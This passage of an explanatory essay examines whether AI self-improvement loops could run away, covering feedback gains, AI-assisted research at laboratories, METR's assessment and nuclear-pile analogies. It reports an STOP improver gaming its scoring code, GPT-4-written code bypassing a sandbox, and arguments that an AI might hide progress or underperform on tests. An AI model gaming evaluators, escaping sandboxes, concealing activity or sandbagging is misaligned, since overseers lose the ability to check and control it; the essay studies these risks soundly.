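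The improvements did not always carry over so well. The best Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini. With two Claude models, its scaffolding beat the original by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the improvements work across models, but gains this small are weak evidence. Some of the changes may have compensated for weaknesses that only o3-mini had. If so, Burtsev's χ would be low, because most of the improvement would be lost when the next model arrived.

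To improve its underlying model, an agent would have to rewrite the model's training code and run the training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave this to future work because it needs so much computing. It would also lengthen the generation time from about eight hours to as much as several months. *Live-SWE-agent*, by contrast, has a very short cycle because it changes its own tools while still working on a task (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), but its unchanged model still limits what it can do.

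The benchmark was also fixed. Letting it change would require a supply of harder tasks and a way to check the answers. The *Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to do this by letting the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This happens in stages, so that the standard stays fixed long enough to compare agents.

An agent that can influence its evaluator may raise its score without getting better at its task. In an early STOP experiment, an improver returned its predictions in an unexpected arrangement, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent. Zelikman and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 improvements to code that ran programs inside a sandbox, which limits what they can do. In 0.42 percent of cases, the new code appeared to bypass the sandbox, often with a comment about efficiency. GPT-3.5 did this in 0.12 percent of cases, and warnings did not reduce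 the rate for either model.

In 2015 Yampolskiy asked whether a self-improving program would need some code that never changes, such as the part that checks its work. The STOP results are a practical reason to keep at least part of the evaluator out of the program's reach, as Lenat eventually did with EURISKO.

People also set the budget. To run more than 80 rounds, an agent would have to earn about $275 for each new version or persuade someone to pay. A more efficient search achieves more with the same money, but people designed the better search method in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Similarly, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the rules for choosing agents from the archive fixed in their main experiments, and made only a preliminary attempt to let the system rewrite them.

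### Is there an introspection threshold?

Another proposal is that today's systems level off because they do not have enough access to themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, start from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s considered machines that build other machines and concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can build only simpler ones, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He found that a machine able to copy itself needs two parts, one that builds and one that holds a description of the whole.

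The same trick works in software. Anyone who follows the instruction *Print the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes:"* prints the instruction itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that any kind of program can be written to work with a full copy of its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, examines what it would do and then changes its code. They prove that such a program can modify every part of itself, and that no method can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement.

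They then propose that language models face a similar threshold. To cross it, a system would need a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving, and the ability to use that description to predict the effects of changes. For a language model, that description would include its weights. In their view, current models have only "quasi-introspection", such as some ability to judge their own confidence. They have no scale for measuring a model's complexity, and they say the claim that current models fall below the threshold is an architectural assessment that does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

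In the STOP experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both received the improver's complete source code, and neither could inspect its own weights. GPT-4 improved the code, while GPT-3.5 made it worse. Both had the same access to the improver, so the difference came from GPT-4's greater skill at writing code.

Complete access is not enough for a runaway either. An optimizing compiler can read every line of its own source code, but it stops improving after one round. This is consistent with Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who suggest only that introspection is necessary. Their claim is also limited to what they call complete autonomous self-improvement in their formal setting. Engineers have built better and better language models by making a change, training the model and testing it, without being able to predict what a change to the weights will do. An AI could help build a better successor in the same way,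 without understanding its own weights. If each successor were enough better at this work, the feedback gain could pass 1 without any system crossing the introspection threshold.

Better self-knowledge could still raise the gain. An agent that could predict which changes would fail might need far fewer than 80 rounds to improve as much. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of an agent the same budget but showing only one a detailed record of how its model behaves. If the copy with the record found more useful changes, and its lead grew from round to round, introspection would be contributing to the feedback. A constant lead would suggest a one-time advantage, like that of a better editing tool.

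## AI laboratories whose models help build the next models

An AI laboratory can change the underlying language model, which a coding agent that only rewrites its own scaffolding cannot do. The laboratory uses one model to find better training methods, trains a successor with them, and uses the successor in the next round. If we treat the whole laboratory as the system, including its models, staff, computers and tests, little stays fixed except the supply of chips and skilled people, and even that grows with the company's budget. The evaluator combines benchmark scores with researchers' judgement about which results to trust.

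### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any tendency of those models to overrate AI's role would have raised the figure.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up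 only a tiny part of the agents' output.

OpenAI estimates in its second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

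The most important ideas still came mainly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the researchers who ran the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

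### Why a share of the work is not a gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 26 days of the work instantly. The project now takes 74 days, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. This speed-up happens once, and any further gain depends on how much more of the work the next model can do. If that model does only 2 more days of the work, research becomes another 3 percent faster. If it does 20 more days, research becomes another 37 percent faster. A laboratory where AI does 26 percent of the work could be in either position.

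AI can also do a larger share of the work without making research much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of that code may be for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. OpenAI also says that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

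OpenAI's own figures show that its agents' working time has grown far more than the pace of its models' progress. Infobae reports that the agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the pace of progress in OpenAI's models since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, estimates 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. The pace may still rise, because much of the agents' extra work is too recent to have affected a finished model.

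### One improvement, followed around the loop

To estimate the gain itself, Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links between three variables:

- **Algorithmic efficiency (A)** is how little computing power a laboratory needs to train a model of a given ability. The computing needed to match GPT-2, for example, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.
- **Capability (C)** is a model's score on Epoch's index.
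- **Research effort (R)** combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments.

Better efficiency raises capability, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency further. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its three links, so one very weak link makes the whole loop weak.

Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that makes it 10 percent more efficient. Epoch's data imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so a 10 percent improvement adds about 0.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises research effort by about 9 percent, so 0.6 points would raise it by 5 to 6 percent.

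The last link is the returns ratio r, which compares how strongly research effort speeds progress with how fast progress gets harder. The estimate for r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The extra effort then eventually raises efficiency by another 5 or 6 percent. The next trip around the loop adds about 3 percent, and the one after that adds less than 2. The original 10 percent gain grows to about 25 percent before the improvements die out.

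The feedback gain in this example is a little under 0.6. It would reach the threshold of 1 if each extra point made research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had that effect on its research.

The 9 percent is the weakest number here. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies did not clearly show then that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold improvement spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and a wider survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

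The growth of efficiency is also uncertain. They use an estimate of threefold a year, but a newer one for the whole process of building a model is tenfold. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1. Putting these alternatives into their formula gives very different gains:

| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Gain if efficiency triples each year | Gain if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
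|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination gives an r above 1, and it probably overstates r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much more than threefold, which would mean a lower r.

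The effect of each point may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made researchers 1.3 times as productive, and the last 8 raised this to four times. The average is still 9 percent a point, but each of the last 8 points adds about 15 percent, and the gain is already about 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing like this. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but do not rule it out in the near future.

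Their calculation leaves out the revenue from better models, which laboratories use to buy more chips and train still better models. Counting this loop would raise the gain, though much of the laboratories' funding still comes from investors betting on later models.

### Forethought's case that r is above 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. As the software improved, the same chips could run more AI researchers, so progress would accelerate if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, were above 1.

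Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The software data come from several fields. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The efficiency of programs that play Go doubled about every 4 months.

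Language models matter most here. One study found that their training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It left out improvements made after the main training, such as better instructions and tools. Another analysis found that the cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about 6 months and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

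The value of r depends on how fast both efficiency and research effort grow. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year. If efficiency doubles every 6 months, it grows fourfold in a year, and r is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 3, or 1.26. With a doubling time of 8 months, r is 0.95. At the two ends of the confidence interval for the doubling time, r is 1.5 and 0.54. The evidence for an explosion is therefore only slight, since a plausible change in one growth rate brings r below 1.

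Estimates of r may be too low or too high. Measures of efficiency leave out abilities that earlier models lacked, and Forethought thinks these have added more to AI's usefulness than efficiency gains in existing abilities have. Including them would raise r. But the historical data come from decades in which computing power also grew enormously, and software may improve more slowly without that growth.

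People still do part of the research, so today's laboratories could have an r above 1 without having passed the tipping point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency currently increases research effort by only about 50 percent, so r would have to exceed about 1.8 to pass it.

### Does scarce computing power cap the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

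The importance of this depends on how much extra thinking can replace experiments. At one extreme, testing each idea takes a fixed number of chips, so more researchers achieve nothing once all the chips are in use. At the other, clever researchers can choose the right idea without running a test. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate where laboratories lie between these extremes from how they responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but the results were inconclusive.

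OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and reports median answers of 30 percent of their team's computing or 40 percent of its people. In a standard economic model, the two answers are consistent with each other if computing accounts for about 60 percent of research output and people for about 40 percent. Losing either amount would then cut output by about 19 percent, so the agents would be making the teams about 1.23 times as productive. The questions were hypothetical, so this evidence is indirect and gives only a rough estimate.

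If AI replaced all the people, the agents would take over that 40 percent. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for this case, based on how far a better model can substitute for more copies of a weaker one. With an r of 1, the formula gives a gain of between 0.4 and 0.8. On these figures, even fully automating the researchers' work would not be enough, because most of the output would still depend on the supply of chips.

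Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing needed for a training run, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The calculation above leaves out this effect and the additional copies of the AI researchers that the same chips could run. Forethought thinks shorter training runs could also overcome the delay of several months between one generation of models and the next.

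Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues weakens this reply. They found that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. With research effort tripling each year, these rates correspond to r values of 0.83 and 0.37. Many improvements seem to help only when a laboratory also uses more computing power. In the most extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until the laboratory has bought enough chips to use it.

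Gundlach's figures cover only the main stage of training and leave out the later stages, where much of the recent progress has occurred. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have three times as many chips next year has little reason to study how to get more from the chips it has. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might find improvements that they now ignore.

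OpenAI's experience in August 2026 at least shows that chips are scarce today. The company restricted work on its Astra models for safety reasons, and over the following week the computing they used for one kind of training fell by 59 percent. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run. But we can't infer the size of the cap from this scarcity, because a shortage of chips may hold back research even while better AI is making it much faster.

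### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI, published the most direct outside measurement so far of how fast a laboratory's models are improving. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers had access to Anthropic's training and computing records, the scores of unreleased models, and some of the company's staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

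METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but called this estimate very uncertain. It also saw no strong bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

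The pace of progress can double without a runaway, because a gain below 1 is enough. While staff and computing power grow steadily, a constant gain k eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k), so a gain of 0.47 would make it 1.9 times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to gains of 0.23 to 0.67, which includes the estimate of about 0.6 from the survey of Anthropic's staff.

This conversion assumes that the pace has settled at its new level. If it is still rising, the gain could be higher, and possibly above 1. On a graph of scores over time, a gain of one half makes the line twice as steep, after which it stays straight, while a gain above 1 makes it keep bending upwards. One year of scores is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

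Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She added that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a gain of one half produces a doubling that does not compound, so the doubling alone is not enough to support her forecast.

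In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document of test results that accompanies the model. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress.

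The estimates also rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 from the later Claude Haiku 5.5 card, and 1.9 from METR. These numbers don't show that research itself got faster over those weeks. METR said its figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it had included newer, unreleased models.

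Outsiders cannot check most of this, including the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which may be a good reason for removing the evidence. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

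### Another explanation for the doubling

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents were still too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025. The best models in the industry are also not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as one might expect if AI assistance had caused a second doubling.

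METR had considered similar explanations. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. This does not fully answer nostalgebraist's argument, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, and he attributes that to a new training method, which laboratories can keep scaling up for years.

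A single large jump could also make a line look steeper. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version fitted the scores quite well by assuming a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but by the same formula it would need a gain of only about 0.4.

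OpenAI credits AI with a smaller role in its progress. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company's models improved unusually fast in 2026 at predicting text, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the best guide to progress. OpenAI attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Pachocki nevertheless thought that AI-driven research might bring many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. Two leading laboratories therefore explain a similar change quite differently, and neither has published enough data to show which explanation is typical.

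### What agents fail at, and whether it matters

Researchers outside the laboratories have tested whether agents can do research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended similarly.

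In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the improvement from the paper's method.

Both studies are small, but they agree with what OpenAI's researchers said about where their central ideas came from. The studies are good evidence that AI could not yet replace a research team in 2026, but weaker evidence about the gain, because a model can speed up research without being able to do it alone. For example, an assistant that halves the time to test each idea raises research effort even if every idea comes from a person.

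The models' research judgement also seems to be improving. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, compared with half for models from 2025.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects the loop to weaken, but because friction grows with scale. A larger laboratory has more code to keep compatible, more teams to coordinate and more expensive training runs that a mistake could ruin. In Burtsev's terms, χ would fall because less of each improvement would reach the next model. This would offset some of the benefit of better AI even if the models kept improving.

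But AI may also remove friction. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns technical problems more than disagreements over what to build. Lambert could be right about coordination and still overestimate its effect on the gain.

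Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop was several times too weak to sustain acceleration. The lower estimates in the table above would support him. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive and r were 1, the gain would be between 0.14 and 0.28, so the loop would have to become roughly four to seven times as strong. METR's later estimate for Anthropic points to a stronger loop, unless nostalgebraist is right about the cause.

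Forecasters often use benchmarks to estimate how long a task AI can complete, then extend the trend. In November, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates of the longest tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time were 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google, and the gap was growing.

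This is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts a runaway from benchmarks alone. Real research involves unclear goals and unfamiliar code, and METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. But the company data could understate improvement. Researchers choose which tasks to give to AI, and if they hand over harder ones as the models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

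An experiment could avoid both problems. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to run randomized trials of how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could give half its teams its newest model for several months and leave the other half with the previous one. If the two models were 2 points apart on Epoch's index and r were 1, the teams with the newer model would have to do about a third more research than the others for the gain to reach 1.

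## Whether a step-by-step search can miss the tipping point

Such a trial would measure the gain between two models at one company. The gain could still pass 1 before the next trial, or when researchers combined two abilities they had tested separately, or through improvements spreading between companies. A system could also become dangerous while its gain stayed well below 1. More accurate trials would not solve these problems, which come from testing one addition to one system at a time.

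### Almost critical, one hour earlier

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI, so the world would change visibly before any runaway takeoff. In a dialogue with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker version usually comes first but doubted that it would come early enough to matter (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). As an example, he wrote that a pile that could almost sustain a nuclear chain reaction existed "one hour earlier" than the first pile that could.

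*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a nuclear reactor that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. They stacked 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. On 2 December 1942, Fermi told an assistant to pull a control rod out another twelve inches. This raised k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced, to 1.0006. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

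Yudkowsky stressed the "very huge gap" between how a pile behaves at k = 0.999 and at k = 1.001. The gap is real, but it takes many cycles to appear:

| Cycles completed | Total from one unit at k = 0.999 | Total from one unit at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

The doubling time implies that an average cycle in Fermi's pile took about a tenth of a second, so 10,000 cycles took about 17 minutes. If an AI laboratory needed six months for each cycle, 10,000 cycles would take 5,000 years. With a gain of 1.0006, its improvements would take almost 600 years to double in size. A research loop that barely passes the threshold would therefore run away quickly only if its cycle were very short. Otherwise, the gain would have to jump well past 1.

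In Yudkowsky's scenario, developers see an AI produce a better version of itself, get excited and jump to ten times the computing power. Fermi's team, by contrast, added uranium one layer at a time and moved the control rod in small steps, so k, the neutron multiplication factor, never changed much between measurements.

The pile also had a more dangerous threshold close by, at a k of about 1.0065. Roughly 0.65 percent of the neutrons appear some seconds after an atom splits. Below the higher threshold, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows. Above it, the other neutrons are enough to keep the reaction growing, and it grows far too fast for anyone to stop by hand.

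AI research could have a similar pair of thresholds. Suppose quick changes to an agent's scaffolding contribute 0.5 to the gain and slow changes to the model's training contribute 0.6. The total is 1.1, so the loop can grow, but training runs that take months still limit its speed. If the contribution from scaffolding alone later passed 1, the loop could grow over hours instead. A laboratory that measured only the total gain would not know it was approaching this second threshold.

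### How physicists measured the approach

Fermi's team knew much more than an hour in advance that the pile was close to the threshold. Uranium constantly emits a few neutrons of its own. Like an improvement in a loop with a gain below 1, each neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) in total, so the neutron count rises steeply as k approaches 1.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, explains how the physicists predicted the layer at which the pile would become critical. They plotted the square of the pile's effective radius, divided by the neutron activity at its centre, against the number of layers. Near the threshold the activity approaches infinity, so the plotted value approaches zero, and the physicists could extend the line to zero to find the critical layer.

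A simplified version ignores the radius. Suppose a detector counts 100, 125, 167 and 250 neutrons a minute after 10, 20, 30 and 40 layers. It is hard to tell from these numbers when the count will grow without limit. But if we divide 1 by each count, we get 0.010, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004, which form a straight line that reaches zero at 60 layers.

Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* reports that tests on the afternoon before the experiment showed the pile was rapidly approaching critical size. *Assembly for the Test*, also from Atomic Archive, describes the next morning. Each time the rod came out, Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph and said the pen would level off there, and he was right every time. Before the final twelve inches, he said the pen would not level off.

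For AI, the equivalent of the neutron count would be the total improvement that eventually follows from one small, known improvement. A laboratory could estimate k for each generation of models and plot 1 − k. If k were 0.40, 0.52 and 0.64 for three successive generations, 1 − k would fall by 0.12 per generation and, at that rate, reach zero after three more generations.

Such a line would be much less reliable than Fermi's. METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with any gain from 0.23 to 0.67, a range wider than the whole rise in this example. Each layer of Fermi's pile was much like the last, but a new generation of models may bring new data, more computing power and a different training method all at once. The line could also bend because a more capable AI may change the gain itself, as if the neutrons in the pile could add uranium to it.

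The same account of Chicago Pile-1 describes how the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb released three times the expected energy because a form of lithium that its designers thought was inert took part in the reaction. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that people are "very, very far" from understanding AI as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. This seems right, and it limits how far ahead anyone should extrapolate the trend. But measuring the gain repeatedly requires less understanding than predicting it from theory, and even a rough trend would give some warning.

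Burtsev notes that a loop that has just passed the threshold looks like ordinary acceleration, so watching the speed of progress would be less informative. A search could therefore miss the tipping point even if nothing sudden happened.

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes the threshold in a nuclear pile from the sudden jump in explosive power that came with the atomic bomb. People sometimes confuse the two and take the comparison to mean that AI will arrive as abruptly as the bomb did. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Most of that jump came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones, and very little came from the threshold in a single pile. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of the jump in AI.

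### Parts that do nothing alone

Adding self-improvement gradually doesn't help find the tipping point if the benefit comes only with the last part. niplav (2024), in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, notes that 99 percent of an algorithm usually doesn't provide 99 percent of the benefit, or even 1 percent: "It simply doesn't work." For example, a program can find a name in an alphabetical list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the name. Without the line that discards a half, the program checks the same entry forever.

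*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which maps the disagreements about rapid AI progress, calls this a case of "missing gears". Its example is a computer simulation of a human brain, which at 99 percent complete would presumably have far less than 99 percent of a brain's abilities. If self-improvement works this way, researchers could add nine abilities, see no feedback, and then pass the threshold with the tenth.

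Christiano argued that before some AI is great at self-improvement, "there will be AI that is mediocre at self-improvement". Many people are trying to make AI useful, and a slightly worse version is usually easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. He argued, for example, that if a company could raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over.

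niplav describes an unfinished version of a good algorithm, while Christiano describes a finished version of a worse one. For example, a half-written fast sorting program is useless, but people already had slower sorting programs that worked. Self-improvement would arrive without warning only if the best design failed when a part was missing and every simpler design failed too.

Yudkowsky thought that a nearly complete version of something quite often has only a small part of the full version's effect. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas companies do select AI for usefulness. This weakens the chimpanzee example,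 but as Yudkowsky replied, human evolution still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can bring many new abilities at once.

The record since 2021 favours Christiano on the order of events. Yudkowsky expected mediocre self-improvement to come a month, or possibly an hour, before great self-improvement. In 2023 the STOP experiment produced a program that was mediocre at improving its own code, and three years later coding agents are still far from runaway self-improvement. Those programs changed only their scaffolding, but for many months AI models have also been useful assistants in training their successors.

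However, the order alone doesn't determine how long the final stage will take. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human input. He expected this ability to improve continuously, and self-improvement to start at about the pace human researchers had already reached. Although he argued for a slow takeoff, he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

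niplav cites a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing 20 percent of the work to doing all of it in about three years, with a 10 percent chance that this takes less than ten months. niplav thinks it could be much faster, because far better algorithms than the brain's probably exist. But niplav also mentions evidence against this. The surprisingly good algorithms that people discover are usually "galactic", which means that they only save time on problems too large to occur in practice.

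An AI might also hide its progress. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal only 95 percent of its activity would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it. The operators would then see no minor incidents before a major one. This argument applies more to an AI acting against its developers than to ordinary research, where companies want the AI's help and notice when they get it. But an AI that deliberately did badly on tests of its research ability would make the measured gain too low.

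The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small example of how a step-by-step search can mislead when one component's effect depends on another. Self-editing barely helped without the archive of earlier agents, so researchers who had tried self-editing before adding the archive might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

### A loop between two laboratories

Suppose two AI laboratories each have an internal gain of 0.7, so an improvement at either one fades if nobody else uses it. They also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models. As a result, an improvement of one unit at either laboratory leads to 0.4 units at the other in the next cycle. If laboratory A makes a single improvement, this happens:

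| Cycle | Improvement at A | Improvement at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.14 |

In the second cycle, A gets 0.7 × 0.70 from its own work and 0.4 × 0.40 from B's, which adds up to 0.65. The total for both laboratories grows by 10 percent every cycle, so the combined gain is 1.1, although neither laboratory's gain exceeds 1 on its own. Anyone who watched only A for two cycles would think its improvements were dying out.

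Burtsev proves the general result for any number of linked laboratories, assuming that improvements pass between them without delay. He arranges the gains in a table, with each laboratory's internal gain on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories in the other cells. The network's growth depends on the table's spectral radius, the factor by which the total eventually grows each cycle. In his full model, the entries also account for how quickly research gets harder at each laboratory.

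When two laboratories each have a gain below 1, their combined gain exceeds 1 if the product of the two transfers is greater than the product of the two shortfalls, the amounts by which each gain is below 1. Here the transfers give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the shortfalls give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The transfers have to go both ways, because if B learned nothing from A, the improvements would eventually fade however much A learned from B.

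Burtsev also simulates three research environments. The numbers are illustrative, as in his model of a single laboratory.

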